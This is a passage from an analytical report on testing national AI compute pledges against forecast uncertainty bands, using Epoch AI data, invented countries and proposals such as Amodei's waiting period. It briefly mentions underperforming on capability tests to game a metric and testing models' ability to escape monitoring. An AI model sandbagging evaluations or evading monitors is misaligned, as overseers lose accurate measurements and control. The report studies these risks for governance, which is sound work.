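Chips and data centers also have to be paid for. You expected spending on them to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of the world's economic output. Once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, keeping their compute growing fourfold a year would require more than doubling that spending every year. You thought this possible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that five of the largest spenders, including Microsoft and Amazon, were on course to be investing more than their operations brought in by the third quarter of the year. They can borrow to continue, but the trend then also depends on lenders.

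An earlier projection, *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024) by the Washington think tank CNAS, built cost and hardware limits into its curve from the start and drew a 95 percent band around it. It estimated that the largest runs could use about 1,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 by the late 2020s or early 2030s. It assumed that compute was doubling every seven months at the time of writing, which would mean 16-fold growth in the 28 months between GPT-4 and Grok 4. Epoch AI's estimates put the actual growth at 24-fold, so compute at first grew faster than CNAS had assumed. This is only weak evidence about the cost limits, which CNAS expected to matter later.

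Developers might also stop scaling because they no longer need to. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that capabilities could improve faster even if training runs did not grow much, as AI takes over more of the research into better algorithms. An uncertainty band based only on shortages of chips, power and money leaves out this possibility.

### Two forecasts and what has happened since

Two groups published forecasts in the spring of 2025 that make good test cases, although they predicted how many models would pass a threshold, not how large the largest would be. Kumar and Manning projected the total compute that developers would use for training, then divided it among models of different sizes according to past patterns. This gave 90 percent intervals for the end of 2028, such as 45 to 148 models above 10^26 FLOP. They also forecast how many models would be within a factor of ten of the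 largest run to date, and the median stayed at 14 to 16 a year. This count is steadier because an error in the frontier's projected growth shifts the threshold along with the models.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) built its forecast from six inputs. Spending on the largest training cluster, chip performance per dollar and the length of training determine the size of the largest run. The number of notable models, the number near the frontier and the historical spread of model sizes determine how many others pass a threshold. The researchers varied three of these inputs to make three scenarios:

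| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Models near the frontier in 2030 | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The largest cluster costs 33 times as much in the aggressive scenario as in the conservative one. That difference alone makes the range for the size of the largest run far wider than the 4.7-fold range from the fitted growth factor over five years. The researchers also checked whether the scenarios' electricity needs were plausible, which a straight-line extrapolation does not do. In an early version, the median and aggressive scenarios needed more power in 2030 than the researchers thought plausible, so they cut the spending, in the median case from about $300 billion to $200 billion.

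To test the approach, Epoch AI extrapolated from data up to 2022 to predict how many new models would pass four high thresholds in 2024. The predictions were off by 5 models on average, and by 8.5 when they were based on data up to 2019. These results are encouraging about extrapolation in general, but Epoch AI projected the compute trend directly, so the results don't show that the six inputs or the scenarios built from them are right.

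The median forecast had about ten models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, but public evidence supports only two or three. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. Only two had estimates above 10^26, Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, and the Opus 4 estimate was speculative. Nesov's revised figures would put the early Opus 4 models below 10^26. Grok 4 passed that threshold in July.

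The forecast for the start of 2027 was about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP, which now looks less likely because Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models stayed below that threshold. The conservative figure of about ten now looks closer, although OpenAI, Google and xAI could have many large models that nobody outside has measured. Kumar and Manning's intervals run to the end of 2028 and could still prove right, but the total was three in mid-2025 and would have to more than double every year to reach even 45 by then.

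The conservative count may turn out to be the most accurate, but not for the reason its scenario assumed, which was that disappointing progress would make investors hold back. Instead, Anthropic increased its spending on compute about fourfold a year and still released leading models that took relatively little training. Epoch AI had left algorithmic progress out of the forecast because there was little evidence about how it would affect investment. Its scenarios covered a wide enough range to include roughly the actual count, but an assessor who had looked only at spending in 2026 would have picked the wrong one.

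### Choosing a method

A straight line is usually good enough for a target within about two years of the anchor, because the inputs have little time to reach their limits and most of the error comes from the anchor. The assessor should use the interval for a single run, start from a well-measured model or the fitted line, and count the years from the anchor's date.

A projection past 2027 should use the inputs, at least as a check. If the straight line requires more chips than the planned data centers will hold, or training runs longer than a year, the assessor should give the slower projection more weight. Projecting from the inputs also works better for a country with one or two developers, because a list of its data centers and their opening dates is more informative than a line fitted to a handful of models.

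At five years, the main uncertainty is whether investment continues, which a bootstrap on past data cannot measure. The assessor therefore needs several scenarios, each with its own band and a stated probability. Epoch AI gave its three scenarios no probabilities, so their outer edges do not form a 90 percent interval. Assigning probabilities takes judgment, but it can greatly change the band even over shorter periods. Suppose the assessor gives a 30 percent chance to growth of 2.7-fold a year and 70 percent to the old trend. A 90 percent band leaves out only the lowest 5 percent of outcomes, and the slow scenario has six times that probability. The lower edge for three years must therefore fall from 47-fold growth to 20-fold or less.

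## Testing a pledge against the band

Governments rarely write a pledge as a number of operations and a date, so an assessor has to convert it first. A limit on chips becomes the largest run that those chips could complete. A growth limit becomes a ceiling that rises every year. A delay becomes a ratio between the compute that developers would have reached without the pledge and the compute they reach with it. The assessor then compares the result with the uncertainty band for the pledge's end date:

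| Position of the pledged figure | Pledge to restrain | Pledge to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Above the band | Empty | Real effort |
| Inside the band | Undecided | Undecided |
| Below the band | Real restraint | Empty |

A pledge to stay under a ceiling above the band is empty because the country would almost certainly have stayed under it anyway. The reverse applies to a pledge to expand, where a target below the band is empty because the country will almost certainly pass it without the pledge.

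### Restraint pledges from one anchor

At the start of 2027, the largest training run in the invented country of Norland used 10^25 FLOP, and the size of its largest run was growing fourfold a year. Suppose an assessor knows the 2027 figure only to within a factor of 3, but knows Norland's growth rate and the scatter of its runs as well as analysts know the world frontier's, which is a generous assumption for a single country. The central projection for the start of 2030 is 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 90 percent band that extends by a factor of 4.1 each way, from 1.6 × 10^26 to 2.6 × 10^27. The last column below assumes bell-shaped errors on the logarithmic scale.

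| Norland's pledge | Ceiling at the start of 2030 (FLOP) | Verdict | Chance that Norland would otherwise exceed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run above 10^28 | 10^28 | Empty | Under 1% |
| No run above 10^27 | 10^27 | Undecided | 30% |
| Growth of at most fourfold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 | Undecided | 50% |
| No run above 10^26 | 10^26 | Real restraint | 98% |
| No run larger than today's largest | 10^25 | Real restraint | Over 99% |

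Norland's original ceiling of 10^27 was plainly empty when we treated the facts as certain, but it is undecided once we allow for realistic errors. The 30 percent is probably too high, because it would suit a ceiling picked at random, and Norland's government chose this one and could ask its developers about their plans first. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that states mostly sign what they already expect to do. If they are right, an assessor with no other evidence should lean toward calling an undecided ceiling empty.

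Norland's ceiling of 10^27 would not restrain the country if the pledge expires before the spring of 2029, might or might not if it expires in the following two years, and would if it expires later. Someone negotiating with Norland could therefore turn an empty pledge into a real restraint by extending it past the spring of 2031, without changing the ceiling.

A growth limit is easier to judge than a fixed ceiling because the baseline and the limit start from the same run, so an error in that run's compute figure cancels out. Removing that error narrows Norland's band from a factor of 4.1 to 2.4. A pledge of fourfold growth a year still lies in the middle of the band. Norland would have to pledge less than about threefold growth a year for the limit to fall below the band by 2030.

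Training compute at the world frontier grows fivefold a year, with an interval of fourfold to sixfold. A pledge to hold growth to fourfold a year would never become testable against this trend, because fourfold is the bottom of the interval. After three years, the pledge would allow 64-fold growth, compared with 125-fold on the central trend. That gap widens every year, but the projection error from the uncertain growth rate widens exactly as fast.

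Estmark, the invented country whose 10,000 chips could manage at most 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in one run, might also sign Norland's ceiling of 10^27 FLOP. Its signature could matter even though the ceiling is 32 times what Estmark could use. If Norland has a strict ceiling and Estmark has none, Norland's developers have a reason to build data centers in Estmark. The right baseline for Estmark is therefore what would happen there if Norland's pledge were in force and Estmark had not signed, which could be far above anything in Estmark's own record. An assessor who extended that record would conclude that signing had no effect, even if it had kept an industry from moving there.

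### The shortest delay that the data can show

Many proposals would postpone training instead of capping it. Suppose a pledge delays a country's developers by d years and leaves their growth rate unchanged. On any later date they have only reached the compute they would otherwise have had d years earlier:

compute without the pledge = C0 × g^t

compute with the pledge = C0 × g^(t − d)

Dividing the first line by the second leaves g^d, so neither the anchor nor the date affects the ratio. If the band extends a factor of k below the central projection, the delay takes the country out of the band only when g^d is larger than k. Taking logarithms gives the shortest detectable delay:

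d = ln(k) / ln(g)

If training compute grows fivefold a year, it takes ln 30 / ln 5 = 3.40 / 1.61, or about 2.1 years, to grow by an error factor of 30. For an error factor of 3, it takes about 0.7 years. The table gives these times in months for three growth rates. The slowest, 2.7, is the rate for frontier models if training runs stop getting longer.

| Error factor k | Growth of 2.7 a year | Growth of 4.2 a year | Growth of 5 a year |
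|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a confident anchor and no other error) | 13 | 9 | 8 |
| 4.1 (Norland's three-year band) | 17 | 12 | 11 |
| 30 (a speculative anchor) | 41 | 28 | 25 |

If the only anchor for the band is a speculative estimate, a developer could keep its training compute flat for two years and remain inside the band. The test is also less sensitive when growth is slower, because each month of delay then leaves the developer with a smaller shortfall in compute. An industry slowdown unrelated to pledges would therefore make real pledges to delay harder to detect.

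### Amodei's waiting period

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out principles for American AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors. A company would have to wait "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

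The wait restricts how a company uses a finished model. It does not directly restrict training compute, so converting it into a compute delay requires an assumption. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) distinguishes rules that only block a company from using a new model internally from rules that also block further training. She prefers the narrower rule because blocking training would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions for testing, and because better methods would accumulate during the pause, ready for use when training resumed. Only the broader rule translates directly into a compute delay.

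The most favorable assumption for the test is that each day of waiting pushes the next training run back by a day. At fivefold growth, a 90-day wait then makes a difference of

5^(90/365) ≈ 1.5

which is well inside even a band of a factor of 3. Other delays compare as follows:

| Delay | Length | Difference in training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own waiting period | 14 days | 1.06-fold |
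| Anthropic's postponed pre-training run | 6 weeks | 1.2-fold |
| Proposed legal minimum, low end | 60 days | 1.3-fold |
| Proposed legal minimum, high end | 90 days | 1.5-fold |
| Use in AI research only of models at least 9 months old | 9 months | 3.3-fold |
| A slowdown of one year | 1 year | 5-fold |

The nine-month rule, which annawang cites, comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its effect would be barely detectable against a confidently estimated baseline.

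Anthropic has adopted the 14-day version on its own and moved its next pre-training run from November 2026 to January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei attributed the postponement to work on safeguards and said no incident had prompted it. Training runs slip often enough that a compute baseline can't distinguish a six-week postponement for safety from an ordinary delay.

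Waits could add up over several generations of models. If each new model had to wait 90 days and nothing else could proceed meanwhile, three waits would total 270 days, a 3.3-fold gap in training compute. Häggström does the same sum for Anthropic's version, assuming six more generations before AI slips out of human control and no progress during the waits. He gets 84 days, which he considers hopelessly inadequate. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model of how AI research might accelerate. They found that a 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Even if training compute fell behind by the full 126 days, the gap would be 1.7-fold.

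Gould and Bostock point out that Amodei had hoped pacing might buy an extra year or two. A delay that long would be visible as a 5-fold to 25-fold gap in compute, if the anchor is good. The wait he actually proposes is too short to show up against the band, but an inspector could still compare it with how soon the company used to put new models to work, which is a more suitable baseline. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every computing job, with its chip-hours and the model involved, and suggest that such logs could also verify a waiting period.

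### Caps far below the frontier

Proposals to halt AI development are much easier to test. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains a draft moratorium that borrows from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under that agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

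Testing the pledge for the United States doesn't require a projection. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute, 500 times the cap. The estimate is speculative, but even if it were 31 times too high, the true figure would still be 16 times the cap. At fivefold annual growth, the ban would take the American frontier back almost four years from Grok 4, to a level between GPT-3 and PaLM.

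China's leading models are closer to the cap. Scher and colleagues put DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. If a model of that size grew at China's slower rate of 2.9-fold a year, it would reach about 10^26 FLOP in three years, or 100 times the cap. Dividing by 35, the error factor for a speculative anchor over three years, gives 2.8 × 10^24, which is still above the cap, so the cap would restrain China too.

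Most other countries have never trained a model above 10^24 FLOP, and the cap would have no effect on many of them at first. Scher and colleagues want them included because the leaders' restraint would not last without them. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months, and that if an agreement covered only those two countries, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

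The draft also fits the finding by Downs that deeper agreements come with stronger enforcement. It would track new chips from the factory, place inspectors in data centers and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that it has no political support at present. Governments have little wish to sign a pledge deep enough to give a clear result in this test, and the 60 to 90 days that an AI company's chief executive proposes are far too short for the test to detect.

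### Pledges to expand

The expansion pledges that governments have made concern computing capacity, which grows more slowly than the largest training runs. A fair test needs a baseline for the same kind of capacity under the same kind of owner:

| Pledge or proposal | What it counts | Promised growth a year | Closest baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2025 to 2030 | Speed of public AI computers | 1.8-fold | 1.35- to 1.5-fold, from a steady budget |
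| European Union, five to seven years | Data center capacity of all kinds | 1.17- to 1.25-fold | 1.6-fold, for AI data centers only |
| 15 percent European share, if due by 2031 | Share of world AI compute | 1.9-fold in Europe | 1.6-fold |

The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promised to expand the AI Research Resource, a set of public computers for researchers, from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. An exaFLOPS is a measure of speed, equal to 10^18 operations a second. Twentyfold growth in five years is 1.8-fold a year. The promise would look tiny against a baseline of frontier training compute, which would grow 3,125-fold over the same period.

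A better baseline is the computing power Britain's public machines would have had without the pledge. The performance a dollar buys in AI chips grows by 35 to 49 percent a year, depending on the period measured. If the government had spent the same amount in 2030 to replace its 2025 machines, the new ones would have been 4.5 to 7.3 times as fast. Reaching the pledged twentyfold increase takes roughly three to four and a half times as much money, so by this baseline the pledge is a real effort. Even this baseline may be too high, because it assumes a steady budget for replacements, and the roadmap warned that most of the country's public research computers would reach the end of their lives within 18 months.

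In its earlier response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the government had pledged to expand "sovereign compute capacity by at least 20x by 2030". If "sovereign" included private data centers in Britain, the pledge was probably empty. The roadmap counts £44 billion of private investment in AI data centers in one year, compared with a little over £1 billion of public money for the AI Research Resource over five. World computing capacity was growing 2.6-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it 119-fold by 2030, so a country with only average growth would pass twentyfold long before the deadline.

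The government also said that the expansion was critical for Britain to keep pace. If world capacity kept growing at that rate, the public computers' share of it would fall to about a sixth of what it was, even with a twentyfold expansion. A pledge can be a real effort measured against the country's own baseline and still fall well short of its stated purpose. Keir Starmer's government, which made the promise, left office in 2026, and this comparison does not address whether a successor will carry it out.

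In 2025, the European Commission set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data center capacity within five to seven years. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project on Europe's future in AI, lists known and announced AI data centers of at least 10 megawatts. It projects that their capacity will grow about tenfold, from about 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031. If the EU's goal covered only AI data centers, these known and announced projects would meet it even if half of the expected additions never opened.

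But the goal covers data centers of all kinds, and most existing ones are not used for AI. The 19 gigawatts of new AI capacity would triple the total on its own only if the starting total was 9.5 gigawatts or less. The forecast also includes Norway and the United Kingdom, which are not in the EU, and Norway alone has 9 percent of the 2031 capacity. The verdict on the goal therefore looks undecided, leaning toward empty. Europe 2031 also assumes that European policy keeps its present level of ambition, so its forecast already includes some of the policy effect an assessor would want to measure.

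In November 2026, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI proposed a more demanding target, according to EUbusiness, of raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent. Europe 2031 puts the share at about 5 percent now. In its default forecast, the share reaches 8 percent in 2028, then falls back to slightly above 5 percent by 2031 as other regions build faster. World capacity in 2031 would be about 373 gigawatts, so a 15 percent share would be 56 gigawatts. That is 2.7 times the capacity Europe is on course to have. Meeting the target would therefore take real effort, unless the forecast for Europe is too low by more than that factor.

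A pledge to reach a certain share of the world's AI compute can be met just because other countries build less than expected. If Europe built only its expected 21 gigawatts and the rest of the world stopped at 119, Europe would have its 15 percent without having done anything extra. An assessor should therefore convert the share into gigawatts at the time of signing and test that figure as well. The pledge should also specify how compute is measured, because the choice of unit changes the share. Europe 2031 puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 11 percent by electrical power but about 5 percent in H100-equivalents. The two figures differ because Chinese chips use more electricity for the same work.

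For pledges with short deadlines, an assessor can often replace the projection with a list of building sites. Epoch AI finds that a gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open by the end of 2028 are already under construction or about to be. A government that promises capacity by then may only be counting these sites.

### Pledges without a compute figure

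Many of the commitments under discussion can't be expressed as a number of computing operations. Amodei's principles include risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. He also praises American steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A country could fulfill all of these while its training compute followed the trend exactly, and anyone relying on a compute test would wrongly conclude that nothing had changed.

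These pledges have their own baselines. The baseline for a promise to test models is the share of frontier models that developers were already testing before release. It can differ between companies in the same country. Anthropic agreed in October 2026 to outside assessment by METR, so a law requiring such assessment would change little there and perhaps a great deal at a competitor. The baseline for incident reports is the number of incidents that companies disclosed before they were required to.

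A compute threshold can still determine whom such a promise covers. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the scope of regulation. A promise to report incidents from models above that threshold could therefore miss incidents like this one, even if every covered developer reported faithfully.

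Slowing capabilities is a different aim from slowing compute. In his earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei called for slower improvement in what models can do. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* describes how Anthropic would measure this by combining tests of finished models' capabilities, tests of their ability to escape monitoring, and how much AI takes part in building new systems. None of these measures has a record comparable to that for training compute.

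A test based on the largest training run would miss the effect of Dean and Larsen's proposal that companies move compute away from research that makes models more capable. In their example, this research takes 66 percent of a company's compute without pacing and 20 percent with it. The company could cut its experiments first and keep its largest training run at nearly the same size. An assessor would instead need a baseline for how companies divide their compute. Dean and Larsen think auditors could measure this division to within about 6 percent even if a company tried to deceive them, which would be far more precise than any outside estimate of a frontier training run. But the assessor would still lack a long record of how companies divided their compute before anyone asked them to change it.

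### The cost of a wrong verdict

If an assessor calls a real pledge empty, the country gets no credit for the training runs it gave up. Its rivals have an excuse to offer nothing in return, and opponents at home can argue that restraint brings no benefit. Other governments will see that giving up training runs was treated the same as giving up nothing, and they will make empty pledges themselves.

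If an assessor calls an empty pledge real, other states may make genuine concessions and get nothing in return. Officials may also plan on having more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities than they do. The government that made the pledge can then resist a stricter one by saying it has already done its part.

Anthropic's disclosure shows how easily the second mistake could happen. Suppose that in 2025 the company had promised to keep its models below 10^26 FLOP. Nesov's estimate for the early Opus 4 models was then about 3 × 10^26. Fivefold growth would have raised that to 1.5 × 10^27 a year later, 15 times the promised ceiling, so an assessor who trusted the estimate to within a factor of 3 would have called the pledge a real restraint. Yet most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 stayed below 10^26 FLOP without any such promise. An assessor who labeled the estimate speculative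 would have returned "undecided", which was the right answer on the evidence available.

How much certainty to demand depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the pledge is real. An assessor who has to choose one verdict or the other should call it real only if

p × (cost of calling a real pledge empty) > (1 − p) × (cost of calling an empty pledge real)

For Norland's ceiling of 10^27, p is at most about 0.3. Calling the pledge real then makes sense only if dismissing a real pledge would do more than 2.3 times as much harm as accepting an empty one. That might be true early in a negotiation, when Chayes and Chayes would expect a modest first promise to lead to a better one. It is unlikely if other countries are about to reduce their own training in return.

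Allowing an undecided verdict makes mistakes rarer but leaves many pledges unrated. A 90 percent band leaves a 5 percent chance of error at each edge, which amounts to treating a wrong verdict as 20 times as bad as no verdict. Negotiators who need verdicts more often could agree on a 50 percent band. Norland's band would then extend a factor of only 1.8 each way, and the shortest detectable delay at fivefold growth would fall from about 11 months to a little over 4. A 90-day wait would still be undecided, and a verdict at the edge of the band would be wrong a quarter of the time.

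## Checking whether a country could keep the pledge and advance just as fast

A ceiling below the uncertainty band forces a country to train with less compute than it otherwise would have, but its AI models may still improve as fast as before. Developers can find better algorithms, which give the same capability for less compute. They can copy a stronger foreign model through distillation, or do more reinforcement learning if the pledge covers only pre-training. They can also move compute from the largest training run into experiments, or into running finished models for longer.

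### Effective compute

Researchers combine compute and algorithms into one quantity, called effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's methods needed to reach the same result, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. A training run of the same size then has three times as much effective compute.

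Suppose that at the start of 2027 Norland pledges to let its largest training run grow only twofold a year, half its usual factor of 4. By 2030 the run could reach at most 8 × 10^25 FLOP. This is below Norland's band, which starts at 1.6 × 10^26, so the compute test would call the pledge a real restraint. But suppose also that Norland's algorithms had been improving threefold a year and now start to improve sixfold:

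| | Compute, growth a year | Algorithms, growth a year | Effective compute, growth a year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pledge | 4 | 3 | 12 | 1,728-fold |
| Under the pledge | 2 | 6 | 12 | 1,728-fold |

Norland's models improve exactly as fast as they used to, but whether the pledge slowed them depends on why the algorithms sped up. If developers worked harder on efficiency because of the limit, Norland gave up no progress. If the algorithms would have sped up anyway, then without the pledge Norland's effective compute would have grown 24-fold a year and ended up eight times as large.

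Even in the second case, the delay is shorter when measured in effective compute than in raw training compute. Without the pledge, Norland's largest run would have reached 8 × 10^25 FLOP in the middle of 2028, 18 months before the pledge allows it. But effective compute growing 24-fold a year would have risen 1,728-fold after about 2.35 years, so the pledge delays that rise by less than eight months. A given compute limit causes a shorter delay when algorithms improve faster.

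### How fast algorithms have improved

A sixfold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is realistic. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many benchmarks into a single capability scale and estimates a gain of about that size. Epoch AI's threefold estimate is more cautious. The sixfold estimate probably includes some gains that are not purely algorithmic. For example, a distilled model looks unusually efficient because its compute total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher model.

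Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models supports a high rate of algorithmic progress. According to 机器之心, he wrote that algorithmic progress had driven most of the growth in capabilities over the past few years. He also thought that a developer with no limits on its internal research could stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10^26 FLOP.

Chinese models improved about half as fast as the frontier in 2025 with almost no increase in training compute, judging by two releases. DeepSeek-R1, from January, and Kimi K2 Thinking, from November, took similar amounts of compute by Epoch AI's estimates. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, DeepSeek-R1 scores 139.3 and Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.1. The world's best score rose from 142.3 to 154.0 over roughly the same months. Kimi K2 Thinking also came within 2.4 points of Grok 4,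 whose estimated training compute was more than a hundred times larger. Better algorithms may not explain all of this, since the developers could also have learned from stronger models or done reinforcement learning that the estimates miss.

### Whether algorithms need compute too

Researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so a shortage of compute could slow algorithmic progress as well. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated how large this effect might be in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure capability by METR's time horizon, which is how long a person would need for software tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. The horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

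In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve through experiments. Over time the two growth rates settle into a fixed ratio:

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency = (λ / β) × growth rate of experimental compute

Here λ measures how much additional experiments speed up research, and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Since time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues conclude that capability growth is proportional to compute growth. If compute grows half as fast, time horizons do too. Their growth rates are logarithmic, so slowing from fourfold a year (two doublings) to twofold (one doubling) is a halving.

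The result applies to all the compute a developer uses for research and development, while most proposed ceilings cover only training runs. For Norland, with algorithms that would otherwise improve threefold a year, the difference is large:

| | Compute | Algorithms | Effective compute | Pace compared with no pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pledge | 4 | 3 | 12 | 100% |
| Only training runs slow down | 2 | 3 | 6 | 72% |
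| Experiments slow down equally | 2 | 1.7 | 3.5 | 50% |

A ceiling on training runs would slow Norland's progress by a little over a quarter, as long as its developers could keep expanding their experiments. A limit on all research compute would slow it by half.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share the same algorithms. A single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91 percent of the variation that remained after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, although the gains leveled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the link between training compute and capability, but the comparison did not test whether algorithmic progress depends on experiments, which is the part of the model that matters most for a pledge.

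The historical record can't settle that question either, because research staff grew steadily at the same time. When Whitfill and colleagues included staff as a separate input, halving compute growth cut capability growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. They also assume that AI won't take over enough of the research to make compute less of a constraint. But AI researchers would run on chips, so a limit on total compute would still restrain them, though a ceiling on training runs would not.

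*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute behind the experiments in each original paper. Nine of them used a negligible amount, because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical calculations and could be tested without a full training run. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute used to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019. About half would also have been possible under a cap of eight H100 chips, compared with the 10,000 that Estmark has.

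These figures understate how much compute research takes, since published papers leave out failed experiments and often the later work of checking that an idea holds up in larger models. On the other hand, researchers with less compute would probably use it more carefully. A more serious problem is that Barnett counted minor adjustments and new model designs equally, so half of the innovations may not account for half of the progress.

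His data also offer some support to Whitfill and colleagues. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028. A cap on research compute at that level could then slow algorithmic progress, even though it would have stopped little of the earlier work. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on single training runs would not restrict any of this research.

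Some algorithms also help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains one model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the 2026 methods look 3.3 times as efficient. But at the 2025 scale of 10^25 FLOP, the new methods might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 2.5. If that difference recurred every year, a country whose training compute stayed flat for three years would gain about 16-fold from algorithms, rather than the 37-fold an assessor would expect from past measurements.

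Davidson suspects that the real difference is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their compute has grown much. He is asking whether AI research could accelerate without more hardware, but the same correction applies to a country under a compute ceiling. An assessor who multiplies a low compute figure by the published rate of algorithmic progress will somewhat overestimate how well the country can do.

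For a single country, though, the biggest weakness in the argument that limiting compute slows algorithmic progress is that the country's developers can use ideas from abroad. Barnett traced 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, and only five came from DeepSeek. If Norland alone limits its research compute, it can still learn from experiments elsewhere, at least the published ones. If the leading countries all limit theirs, there will be fewer ideas to borrow. Frontier companies now keep much of their research secret, which makes borrowing harder, so a unilateral limit would slow Norland more.

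### More reinforcement learning, copying, and running models longer

A pledge that counts only pre-training leaves reinforcement learning unrestricted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pre-training barely improved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later. Nearly all of its progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a ceiling has to include those stages too.

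When a country distills a model, training it on the outputs of a foreign "teacher" model, most of the compute is counted in the other country's total. For a ceiling, double counting does no harm, so the assessor can add the teacher's compute to the student's total. Inspectors would need access to the training data to find out whether a model had a teacher. Distillation is also more useful for keeping up with the frontier than for leading it.

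After training a model, a developer can improve its results by letting it work longer on each problem or by running many copies at once. The compute this uses isn't training compute unless the results are used for training. A country with a strict ceiling on training compute and plenty of chips could therefore assign far more AI agents to research than its rivals.

### Other quantities a pledge could use

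Since a ceiling on training runs leaves so much open, an assessor might prefer a baseline for something else:

| Quantity | Past trend | Assigning it to a country | Ways to game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip stock | World sales and some national estimates since 2022 | By location or owner | Smuggling, renting abroad, leaving chips in storage |
| Compute spending | Several years, for a few companies | By headquarters | Discounts, subsidies, paying through foreign subsidiaries |
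| Epoch Capabilities Index | Models released since at least 2021 | By headquarters | Keeping strong models unreleased, underperforming on tests |
| Pretraining loss | OpenAI since 2022, Anthropic since 2023 | Only the United States has data | Training in ways that make the loss look worse |
| Share of compute for capabilities research | No long public record | By headquarters, if companies report it | Relabeling research, using outside compute |

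A limit on the chip stock covers experiments, reinforcement learning and running models as well as the largest training run, so it blocks most ways around a ceiling, but not better algorithms or copying. A limit on spending is looser because chips keep getting cheaper for the same performance, so a country could freeze its spending and still expand its computing power. Whitfill and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's research spending back to 2018, partly from its tax filings, but to convert dollars into operations they had to guess which chips it used and what it paid for them.

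The ECI comes closest to measuring what most governments want to limit, but its trend is less steady than that of training compute. Epoch AI found that the best score began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models. A baseline fitted before then would have been far too low. The public scores also leave out models that companies use only internally. On Anthropic's own version of the index, its best unreleased model scored 186.3 in November 2026, while its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A government could meet a limit on the public score by asking its companies not to release their best models.

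### Pretraining loss

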